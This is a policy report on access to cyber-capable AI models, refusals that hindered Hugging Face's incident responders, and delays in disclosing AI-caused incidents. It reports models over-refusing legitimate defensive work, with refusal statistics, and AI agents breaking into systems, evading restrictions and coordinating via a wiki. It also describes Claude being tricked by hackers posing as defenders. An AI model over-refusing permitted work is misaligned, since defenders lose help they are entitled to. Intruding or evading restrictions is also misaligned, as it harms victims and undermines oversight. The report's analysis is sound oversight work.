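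### When defenders find more than they can fix

VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks vulnerabilities attackers use, focused on fixes when it reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent. *Infosecurity Magazine* covered the review in November 2026 under the headline "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes".

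The figure partly reflects timing. Software makers commonly get 90 days to prepare a fix before anyone publishes the details, and a fast-growing list of reports will always include many recent ones. Anthropic also can't force volunteer maintainers to fix an open-source library. The company had already conceded most of the point in June, when it called checking, disclosing and patching the new bottleneck and promised to shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them.

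Mosk's finding that Glasswing firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before does not necessarily contradict VulnCheck, because it covers only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while Mosk's data show only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Large companies seem to be keeping up with the flaws they publish, but outsiders cannot see how many others remain.

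Until a newly found flaw is patched, someone could steal the details, so a developer choosing which defenders get access should ask whether each applicant can repair the flaws it finds. An applicant with a good plan and no staff might need money for engineers more than model credits. Anthropic's donations to open-source security groups were small compared with its credits, which cost a developer much less to provide than their list price.

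### What happened when drug makers ran the restrictions

US drug regulators have long overseen companies that control access to their own dangerous products. A 2007 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for a drug whose benefits justify its risks only with extra precautions. The strictest versions let only certified doctors prescribe the drug or require patients to enroll. The manufacturer runs the program and reports to the FDA on how well it works. Unlike AI developers, drug companies must get a regulator's approval for the program before they can rely on it.

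Even so, the FDA had trouble telling whether the programs worked. In 2013 the inspector general of the US health department examined 49 of them in *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies Improve Drug Safety*. Nearly half of the manufacturers' assessments lacked information the FDA had asked for, and ten arrived late. The FDA judged that only seven of the programs had met all their goals, and it had no reliable method for measuring their effectiveness. AI developers could easily have the same trouble with their access programs if they count approved members but never measure how many misused the model or made anyone safer.

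The program for fast-acting fentanyl, known as TIRF, shows how this can harm patients. These lozenges and sprays are for cancer patients who have built up a tolerance to opioids, and they can stop the breathing of people who haven't. From 2012, manufacturers jointly ran the program, which required doctors to enroll and pass a test before prescribing the drugs to outpatients. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues later obtained the FDA's records for a 2019 study, *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products*. Analyses of insurance claims five years into the program indicated that about 35 to 55 percent of patients did not have the required tolerance.

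Insys, one of the manufacturers in the program, was meanwhile bribing doctors to prescribe its fentanyl spray. A jury convicted its founder and four other executives of racketeering conspiracy in 2019. Checking doctors' credentials did little good when the company profited from what they prescribed. The FDA tightened the program in 2020, requiring doctors to document a patient's opioid tolerance with each outpatient prescription. An AI developer can watch its members much more closely than a drug maker can watch a clinic, because every request passes through its computers, but it still has a commercial reason to be lenient with a large customer whose use looks doubtful.

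Drug makers also used restrictions to keep out competitors. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to test it against the original, so it needs samples. Some makers refused to sell them, citing the safety rules. Mylan sued Celgene in 2014 for withholding samples of thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, and a related medicine. The refusals were hard to challenge because the safety concern was real. The 2007 law had forbidden companies to use these restrictions to block generics, but gave generic makers no practical way to enforce the ban. By 2018 the FDA had received more than 150 inquiries from companies that couldn't get samples, and some of the inquiries were about drugs that had no REMS.

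Congress responded with the CREATES Act in December 2019. If a manufacturer fails to supply enough samples on commercially reasonable terms, the generic company can sue it. For drugs under the strictest restrictions, the generic company must first persuade the FDA that it will handle the samples safely. The manufacturer then has to sell, and is not liable if the buyer fails to follow the safeguards. A court can order the sale. If the manufacturer had no legitimate reason for the delay, the court can also make it pay up to the revenue it earned from the drug during the delay.

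Security companies could end up in a similar position to the generic makers. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, and it also decides whether other security companies can build products on its restricted models. As of late 2026, it accepts applications for defensive products in which customers can't direct the model, but not for products in which they can. There is a good safety reason for this rule, since customers who could direct the model would have its abilities without going through Anthropic's checks, but the rule also gives Anthropic an advantage over the companies it restricts. OpenAI sells security tools too, but it is more open to resellers, though it still chooses which ones to approve. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a program that lets approved partners put its cyber models into their products and services. By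 September, partners had announced more than 35 of these.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security vendors

The security industry has a similar problem. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given selected security vendors technical details of vulnerabilities before Microsoft publishes its monthly patches. The vendors can then have protection ready when attackers start studying the patches. Microsoft sets the entry rules, which exclude companies that sell attack tools. Microsoft also sells security products that compete with members' products.

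MAPP leaked in March 2012, when exploit code matching material Microsoft had shared with members appeared online days after the patch for a serious Windows flaw. That May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. In July 2025, attackers broke into SharePoint servers around the world before Microsoft had a complete fix, and the company investigated whether the program had leaked again. The following month, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had stopped sending working demonstration code to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those members would instead get a written description when the patch came out. The countries include China, whose rules give vendors two days to report flaws in their products, as Mosk explains.

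An AI developer can cut off a member's access as soon as it notices something wrong, whereas Microsoft can't take back a leaked document. But someone who gets into a model can keep using it to find new flaws, while the details of one month's flaws lose their value as people install the patches. The group that reached Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors also shows that developers need to check members' suppliers and staff as well as the members themselves, which gets harder with each additional member.

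Microsoft's response also suggests that a developer could help secure a company's products without giving the company access. Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from all its models, which keeps the capability away from firms the Chinese government could pressure. But people in many other countries use Chinese routers and cameras, and attackers hijack those devices to build large networks. Anthropic could search these products for flaws itself and report what it finds through coordinated disclosure. The Chinese government would probably learn of some flaws before users had patches, because of its two-day rule. Whether that is worse than leaving the flaws in place depends on the product, so a developer could decide case by case.

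### How to limit the developer's discretion

Publishing the criteria for access is the easiest change to make, and Anthropic has largely done so for Red Team Access. Applicants know what to prepare, and a company that is turned away despite meeting the standard can cite it in an appeal. But attackers can also learn what to fake. Impersonation is a real threat. In 2025, hackers working for the Chinese state convinced Claude that they were doing defensive security tests, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The risk is smaller for criteria that are hard to fake, such as an accreditation or a record of published finds. A developer can publish those criteria and keep its fraud checks secret.

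Published criteria can still exclude skilled defenders. In Mosk's data, people with no listed employer found about 53 percent of all vulnerabilities, yet individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at both companies. A skilled independent researcher could have a better record than many of the firms in the higher tiers and still be ineligible for those tiers. The companies have some reason for this, since an employer can supervise its staff, control their equipment and answer for them. But the companies could make an exception for individuals with a long record of responsible reports, perhaps by having them work on computers that the developer or a university controls.

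Giving reasons for a refusal would help honest applicants correct mistakes and make favoritism harder to hide. The strongest objection is that a detailed explanation would teach impostors how to pass next time. For Specialized Access, some of the information might also come from the US government, which may not allow Anthropic to repeat it. A short reason would avoid most of these problems. Telling applicants that the company could not verify their employer, or does not admit firms that mainly serve the military, reveals very little. Developers could also publish the number of refusals for each reason, so that outsiders would notice if, say, competing security vendors failed unusually often.

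An appeal matters most when the developer is wrong, as OpenAI was when its verification process failed. Reapplying is a poor substitute because the same evidence goes through the same process. Appeals take time and give a malicious applicant a second chance, but a developer can limit both problems by keeping the refusal in force during the appeal. Anthropic already lets applicants for its higher tiers use a lower one while they wait, and could do the same for applicants who appeal. Whoever decides the appeal should not work in sales or have made the original decision. Appeals need not take months, since OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its program within days of learning that its models had attacked the company.

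Letting an outside body choose which defenders get access would do the most to remove the conflict of interest, because the body wouldn't earn anything from the defenders it admitted. It could also apply one standard to several developers, so a hospital network wouldn't have to prove itself to each of them. But an outside body can be slow, may know less about the model than the developer does, and may have interests of its own. A government agency would tend to favor domestic companies, and the June export order showed how abruptly Washington can shut out allies. An industry association might favor its largest members.

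A compromise could be modeled on the CREATES Act. An outside body would certify that an applicant's identity, security and purpose meet a published standard, and the developer would then have to give the applicant access on ordinary commercial terms unless it could show a specific danger. For the first few weeks after a new ability appears, the developer alone would decide who gets access, since the benefit of early access depends on speed. After that it could still suspend anyone who misused the model, but could no longer turn away a qualified competitor.

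The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center could do some of the certifying for small public bodies. It already supports thousands of US utilities, schools and local governments, and OpenAI is running a training and access pilot with it. The center would be a poor choice for applicants abroad, who would need a certifier that other governments trusted. The US government's current role in Specialized Access doesn't fill this gap, because Anthropic's terms don't entitle applicants to admission even after the government has reviewed them.

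## Giving responders access during an attack

An organization that has never applied for defensive access may discover during an attack that it needs it. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. Its responders, the people containing and analyzing the break-in, wanted an AI model to work through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The commercial models they tried first refused much of the work.

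### How Hugging Face analyzed its logs

Hugging Face had caught the intrusion partly by using a language model to sort its security alerts. It then needed to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried frontier models that run on their developers' computers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include real attack commands, exploit payloads (the code an attacker runs on a victim's machine) and traces of the channels the attacker used to control its tools.

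The team switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI). Because the model is open-weight, the team could run it on its own machines, where no provider filters the requests. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the responders used a compressed version to decode the attacker's messages, which the agents had cut into pieces and scrambled with a key. A plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after reproducing the key. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of days, and that none of the attack data or credentials left its own systems.

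The refusals probably did limited harm in this case. *The safety penalty*, an essay by the networking company Cisco's security research group, Talos, says that switching models delayed the response but doesn't say by how long. It also points out that Hugging Face could switch at short notice because its business is hosting open models, and that most organizations could not have done so. The timing was also lucky, because Z.ai had released GLM 5.2 only in mid-June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security company Graphistry considered GLM 5.2 the first open-weight model it could recommend for near-frontier security work.

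### Whose models refused

Hugging Face's first disclosure, on July 16, did not name the models, and press accounts differed on how many there were. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) described a single unnamed model from one leading US company. In *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Soni and Singh wrote for Reuters that several leading US models had declined. The programmer Simon Willison guessed that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

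Hugging Face's second report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), came out on July 27 and resolved most of the confusion. According to noze, it names two Anthropic models, Claude Opus and Fable. A newsletter article, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, name the same two. The first disclosure refers to "providers" in the plural, so another company's model may also have refused, but none of these later accounts names one from OpenAI.

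So the company whose safeguards blocked the analysis was apparently not the one whose models carried out the attack. The refusals were also automatic, and at the time nobody at Hugging Face, Anthropic or OpenAI knew whose model was responsible. It would be wrong to describe them as a developer obstructing an inquiry into its own conduct.

The developer's interests matter earlier, when it decides how strict the safeguards should be. The US government issued the June export order against Anthropic's models. It also initially asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its cyber safeguards, according to Forlini. These actions gave developers good reason to err on the side of blocking too much.

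### What OpenAI offered afterwards

OpenAI says Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and using open models to reconstruct it when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face's admission to Trusted Access for Cyber came too late for the first analysis, but could still help it strengthen its defenses.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration but wrote on X that all defenders needed more powerful models, "not just a few selected ones". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also asked OpenAI's executives for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defenses, and for details of the attack that others could study. His company depends on open models, so his position served its commercial interests as well as security. OpenAI gave a thin answer when Reuters asked whether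 its safeguards were hindering security work. It pointed to the post announcing that it had admitted Hugging Face, but admitting one company did not help others that might be attacked.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Reuters that developers should replace the single refusal layer for everyone with controlled access to particular capabilities. Kothari's proposal accounts better for attackers who, as Soni and Singh note, have tricked models by presenting their work as defensive.

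### Why a filter blocks responders

Suppose a responder finds a suspicious payload on a server, pastes it into a model and asks what the code does and why it failed on one machine. An attacker whose payload has just failed could paste in the same code and ask the same question. The filter scores only the text, so it would score both requests the same. Either person could also claim that the work is authorized.

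*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by what the answer would contribute. Its five factors are how far the answer would advance an attack, how much harm that attack could do, how much the answer would help defense, how often legitimate users need it, and how technically complex the task is. By this standard, a timeline of a finished attack is fairly safe to produce, decoding a payload is riskier, and turning captured fragments into a working exploit is riskier still. A developer could allow timelines and decoding for everyone and reserve exploit construction for verified users.

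That would probably have let through much of Hugging Face's work, but it would not remove the problem. The agents had broken in partly through previously unknown flaws, and a clear explanation of such a flaw could help someone attack another company.

### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI data company Scale AI, provides the most detailed measurement of how often models refuse defenders' requests. It analyzed 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2 percent of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent.

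| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways in) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | None |

The last row is surprising because safeguards stopped Hugging Face from analyzing its logs. The results probably differ because the students' logs contained little attack code, while Hugging Face's were full of it. In the study, models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the rest. The words alone predicted refusal poorly, though, and a request's overall meaning predicted it much better, so responders can't reliably avoid refusals by choosing milder words.

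Saying that the work was authorized seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6 percent of those that didn't. Students may have mentioned it more often when asking for something risky, so Campbell and colleagues removed the claim from refused requests and tried them again. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Part of that fall could be chance, because a model may answer on a second attempt what it refused on the first. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a responder can get help by explaining the situation.

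These figures are rough because the researchers detected refusals by matching phrases and counted vague, watered-down answers as refusals. Their averages also imply that only about one request in twenty contained attack vocabulary, so the finer comparisons depend on small samples.

Evidence about newer models is mostly anecdotal. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes asking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of software Ng's own team had written. One stopped partway, and the other's safeguards tried to pass the job to a less capable model. The team finished the review with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Cisco Talos advises security teams to record how often their own models refuse, which would produce better evidence than these anecdotes.

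### The cost of a strict threshold

A filter gives each request a risk score and blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer sets. Suppose 100,000 people a month ask a model about attack code, of whom 99,000 are responders and 1,000 are attackers. The table compares several policies.

| Policy (all figures invented) | Responders blocked | Attackers admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter: stops 20% of responders and 95% of attackers | 19,800 | 50 |
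| Medium filter: stops 8% of responders and 85% of attackers | 7,920 | 150 |
| Loose filter: stops 2% of responders and 60% of attackers | 1,980 | 400 |
| Strict filter, with verified users exempt | 3,960 | 88 |
| Strict filter, verified users exempt, plus an emergency channel | 990 | 100 |

The strict filter is quite accurate, but about 95 percent of the people it blocks are responders, because responders far outnumber attackers. Moving to the loose filter would admit 17,820 more responders and 350 more attackers, or about 51 responders for each attacker. The strict filter is therefore better only if admitting one attacker does more harm than blocking 51 responders.

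Blocking attackers might justify a filter that also refuses some responders, since a single attacker can do enormous damage. But many of the attackers it stops could use an open-weight model instead, so the developer should count only the extra harm they could do with its better model. A developer also has a reason to be stricter than the public would want, because it takes the blame when someone misuses its model, while a refused responder's losses seldom make the news.

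Identity checks improve the tradeoff because they add information that is missing from the request. The fourth row shows the result if 80 percent of responders verify themselves in advance and 40 attackers also pass verification with false papers or stolen accounts. The strict filter then blocks 3,960 of the remaining 19,800 responders and misses 48 of the remaining 960 attackers, so 88 attackers get access in total. This blocks fewer responders and admits fewer attackers than the medium filter. But the 40 verified attackers face no filter, so the developer has to monitor what verified users do.

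A responder who never applied for verification still has a one in five chance of being refused. The last row adds an emergency channel that gives access to three-quarters of the blocked responders, but also to 12 more attackers.

### Four ways to get help in time

| Remedy | Speed during an attack | Who receives the evidence | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification before an incident | Immediate | The developer | Paperwork, and a tier that may prove too low |
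| Emergency channel with a time limit | Hours, if someone is on duty | The developer | Round-the-clock staff, and impostors |
| Response firm or national cyber agency | Fast with a prior arrangement | The firm or agency, and the developer if they use its model | Fees or queues, and possible conflicts of interest |
| Tested open-weight model | Immediate | Nobody outside, on the victim's own machines | Hardware, expertise, and trust in the model's maker |

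Large organizations should arrange verification and keep an open-weight model ready, because the two fail in different circumstances. Smaller organizations will more often need a response firm or a shared public service.

The easiest way to give responders access is to verify them. OpenAI already had a program for this, so Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, was too sweeping when she said, as SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports, that no frontier provider offered responders verified access. A verified responder still has to send the evidence to the developer. Attack logs can contain working passwords, customers' data and details of unrepaired flaws, and Anthropic normally retains what members of its verification program submit. Responders can remove or replace the passwords first, but they may not have time.

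Responders who use a developer's model may also be sending evidence to a party to the incident. If Hugging Face had used an OpenAI model on July 14, it would have given OpenAI a record of an attack by OpenAI's own models, six days before either company made the connection. OpenAI might have recognized its agents and stopped them sooner, but it could also have seen the victim's evidence before giving its own account. Nobody knew which developer was involved, so advising victims to avoid that developer wouldn't have helped. A developer could instead promise in its access terms to keep responders' files away from its legal and communications staff, and to tell the responder at once if it recognizes its own model in the files.

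An emergency channel would help organizations that had not prepared. The developer could confirm a caller's identity by phoning a number it found independently, since an intruder may control the victim's email. It could then grant access for 72 hours to analyze existing attack material, but not to write new exploits. A time limit reduces the damage an impostor can do, but renewal has to be easy because real incidents often last longer. According to noze, the July attack lasted four and a half days, and 44 percent of the recorded actions took place on a single day. If the developer took a full day to decide, responders could therefore be without access during the worst of an attack.

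Rob Lee of SANS, a security training institute, co-wrote a review of the breach for the Cloud Security Alliance. He is unconvinced by such arrangements: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He is right about any organization that can run its own model, but for a small hospital, a telephone line to the developer could still be much better than nothing. The developer's staff would decide whether to grant the request, which is awkward if the caller suspects that the developer's own model is involved in the attack. An outside duty officer could take those calls.

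Victims may not have to apply for access themselves if they hire a response firm that already has it. OpenAI lets approved partners use its cyber models for customers' incident response, and its pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center could serve a similar purpose for US local governments. But the firm may also work for the developer. Early in its response, OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a large security company, to help check what its models had done on its own network and Hugging Face's. A victim that called CrowdStrike would have shared an adviser with the company responsible, so victims should ask about such ties before handing over files.

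A national cyber agency could vouch for a victim to several developers at once, and it sells nothing to either side. But some victims would hesitate to give their files to a government that might later fine them, and the agency could get more requests than it can handle during a widespread attack. It could reduce victims' reluctance by confirming only that the organization is real and under attack, without taking its files.

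Of the four remedies, only an open-weight model avoids dependence on the developer altogether. Mari DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, adds that it frees investigators from the usage limits commercial providers set for ordinary customers. DeGrazia, who teaches a course on local models, still recommends commercial ones where they do the job better. Cisco Talos warns that buying the hardware can take months and that few security teams have the specialists to run it. Renting dedicated machines from a cloud company is easier, but these are often in short supply, and shared machines may bring back the filters. Software can also send each request to a commercial model and reroute it to a private one after a refusal. This is convenient but gives up confidentiality, because the provider already has the evidence by the time its model refuses.

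Cisco Talos also suggests that an industry could pay for a shared model. The industry's members would have to agree on rules for using the model, and they might all need it at once in a large attack.

The best open-weight models for this work have lately been Chinese, which creates political and technical risks. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that such models could contain hidden backdoors, but points out that a US ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused. Running the model on machines with no internet connection would reduce the danger from a backdoor, but not from a misleading answer. Attackers can use the same models whether or not responders do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Z.ai announced GLM 5.2's successor in August,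 the company acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify the published version.

A fallback model needs testing for mistakes as well as refusals. The July attackers left behind benchmark code that responders could not distinguish from real rootkits, the programs intruders use to hide on a machine. According to SANS, this is why Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. A security team could add similar false evidence to logs from an old attack and see how much of it the model reports as real.

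## Deciding that an incident has happened and who must be told

Before anyone can investigate, someone has to notice what happened, decide that it counts as an incident and report it. The developer usually makes these decisions, and it can prevent an inquiry by deciding that nothing reportable took place. An organization that has been attacked can't ask for help until it knows about the attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the agency that runs the site found out from an email 12 weeks later.

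### How long it took in four cases

OpenAI had asked the agent in the Australian case to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. The agent ran inside the company without the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails released to parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then on June 19 hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12, during a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10.

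Agency staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived, which was 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI was unaware of the break-in for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 before telling the agency. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about OpenAI's delay. The complaint is fair, although the government was also slow to tell the prime minister's office.

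OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public. Its email mentioned that the model had read internal files, but presented this as a "security vulnerability" in the agency's server. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, staff generally report flaws through the software owner's normal procedure, so the choice of inbox was consistent with it. That procedure suits a researcher who has found a flaw and taken nothing, but a company whose agent has already broken in should phone the victim's head of security, because the victim may need to save its logs before it routinely deletes them.

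In the wiki case, outsiders told the public before OpenAI did. Agents doing timed web searches in May and June found a way to post on DSEwiki, a German software developers' site, and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI had meant them only to read the web. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts, rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published their report on September 4. According to Stan's *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (2026), they found the posts by searching the open web.

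*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the first successful post to May 24. Visitors using OpenAI's internet addresses came to the site on June 21 and 22, just before the posting stopped, which suggests that the company knew by then. The visits alone don't prove how much the visitors understood. But *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the story broke. Mowshowitz, a critic of the company, says OpenAI left the wiki out of both its August 26 technical report and its August 31 reply to questions from Congress. On September 5 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

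Anthropic reported its incidents within days of finding them, but the earliest had gone undetected since April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and sent notices on July 27. At first it could reach only two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on July 30 and later changed its diagnosis of the models' behavior.

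| Case | Event to developer's discovery | Discovery to victim's notice | Notice to government | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days | Same day, but the victim already knew of the attack | Hugging Face had told law enforcement by July 16 | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | Same email, then 9 days to reach the prime minister's office | About 6 weeks |
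| DSEwiki | About 4 weeks, judging by OpenAI's visits | No known date; an administrator was already deleting posts in June | Missing from the August 31 reply to Congress, according to Mowshowitz | About 11 weeks, by outsiders |
| Anthropic's three incidents | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days | Anthropic gives no date | 6 days |

Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, but the delay between discovery and notice depends on the developer's choices. OpenAI may have wanted to check its facts before writing to the Australians, which takes time when a review covers billions of runs. But the agency could have started examining its own server without a full explanation.

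Publishing an incident can also lead others to find incidents they missed. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. A month after the wiki report, the foundation that runs Wikipedia published its own investigation. *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026) reports that the foundation found OpenAI agents had tried to misuse a citation tool and had failed to compromise a note-taking service.

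Sydney Von Arx, one of the wiki researchers, doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki episode. This is possible but hard to establish. OpenAI kept testing even though people there already knew that agents were leaving one another messages. Disclosure on June 22 would have had to create enough outside pressure to make the company stop within 19 days.

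### Who decides what counts as an incident

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff assess whether a possible incident qualifies under an internal response plan, judge its severity, investigate it, and analyze whether any law requires a report. OpenAI has to make the initial judgment, since it often has the only record of the event. But the framework describes no outside check on a decision that an event is not reportable. Its risk procedures mainly cover models OpenAI has released. They cover internal use only in some cases, so they may not have covered the Medicare agent, which was internal.

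OpenAI's framework defines severe harm partly as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Messages on a dormant wiki fell far below that threshold, but they showed that agents given harmless tasks would evade restrictions and help one another do it. An investigation in June could have been useful because so little damage had been done. The amount of harm is therefore a poor test of whether to investigate an event, but a reasonable way to decide how urgently to respond.

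On September 16 OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for reporting misalignment, meaning model behavior that departs from what the developer intended. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of behavior from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new internal process for raising safety issues. The voluntary system is an improvement because it can cover events that fall below every legal threshold, but OpenAI still decides how narrowly to apply the definition of misalignment.

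A simpler test would be whether a model entered or altered someone else's system without permission. Staff could apply it without deciding what the model intended or whether the event might have led to a catastrophe. All four cases would meet it. Developers might have few cases to report, since Anthropic found only six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. Those were all security tests, though, and ordinary use by millions of customers could produce many more minor cases. A developer could report serious cases at once and list minor ones monthly.

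### What the law requires in December 2026

The main AI safety laws define reportable incidents more narrowly.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Who judges the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The developer first; the attorney general can sue |
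| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer first; the attorney general can sue |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The developer first; the European Commission can investigate and fine |
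| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office | The signatory first; the AI Office monitors compliance |

The Medicare break-in probably wouldn't have triggered California's or New York's law, because it caused no known injury and nothing close to a catastrophe. If it had, and the deadlines had started when OpenAI recorded the break-in on August 12, OpenAI would have had to notify New York officials by August 15 and California officials by August 27. It didn't email Services Australia until September 10, but neither law would have required it to notify that agency.

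None of the four rules requires a developer to tell the victim. Ordinary data-breach laws don't solve this, because they generally require the organization that held the data to report the breach. That arrangement makes sense when the intruder is a criminal who will never come forward. But an AI developer is an identifiable company with detailed logs, so legislators could require it to notify the owner of any system its model enters. Australia could do this in the AI safety legislation its government plans to introduce in 2027.

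The wiki case is harder to classify. Constantin points out that it fits neither the security-breach category nor the serious-harm category in the EU code. California's provision on deception might cover agents that evade their restrictions, but lawyers could disagree about whether the wiki agents deceived OpenAI and whether their behavior materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's own lawyers would decide first. California also exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so outsiders may never learn whether the company filed one, although the state will publish anonymized summaries from 2027.

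When the deadline starts can matter as much as its length. The New York governor's office says the 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident occurred. If the state applies the rule that way, a developer could gain time by delaying that determination. The EU code is stricter because its deadline starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and it covers cases where that involvement is only reasonably likely.

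Congress has not created a general duty to report AI incidents. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing program, but as introduced it sets no deadline for incident reports and names no recipient for them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, also from 2025, would protect employees who report dangers or violations, which could help when a company's managers and engineers disagree about what counts as an incident. Either bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

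### The deadlines for drug side effects

Drug companies face a similar problem, because they often hear about a patient's illness before anyone knows whether their product caused it. US rules give the maker of an approved drug 15 calendar days to report a side effect that is both serious and unexpected. "Serious" includes death, a threat to life, hospitalization, lasting disability and birth defects. "Unexpected" means the drug's label doesn't already list the effect at that severity. In clinical trials, the sponsor has seven days to report an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that it suspects the drug caused.

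For an approved drug, the company's 15 days to report start when it first receives the information. That information must include an identifiable patient, someone who reported the case, a suspected drug and a harmful event. The company doesn't have to conclude that the drug was responsible, and it doesn't admit that by filing a report. It then investigates and sends a follow-up with what it learns. Less serious cases go into periodic reports.

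An AI rule could work the same way. The minimum facts might be the affected system, the model or account involved, the approximate date and the reason for suspecting unauthorized access. OpenAI had all of these facts for the Medicare portal by August 12. The rule could also specify that a preliminary report is not an admission of fault, which would reduce the legal incentive to wait.

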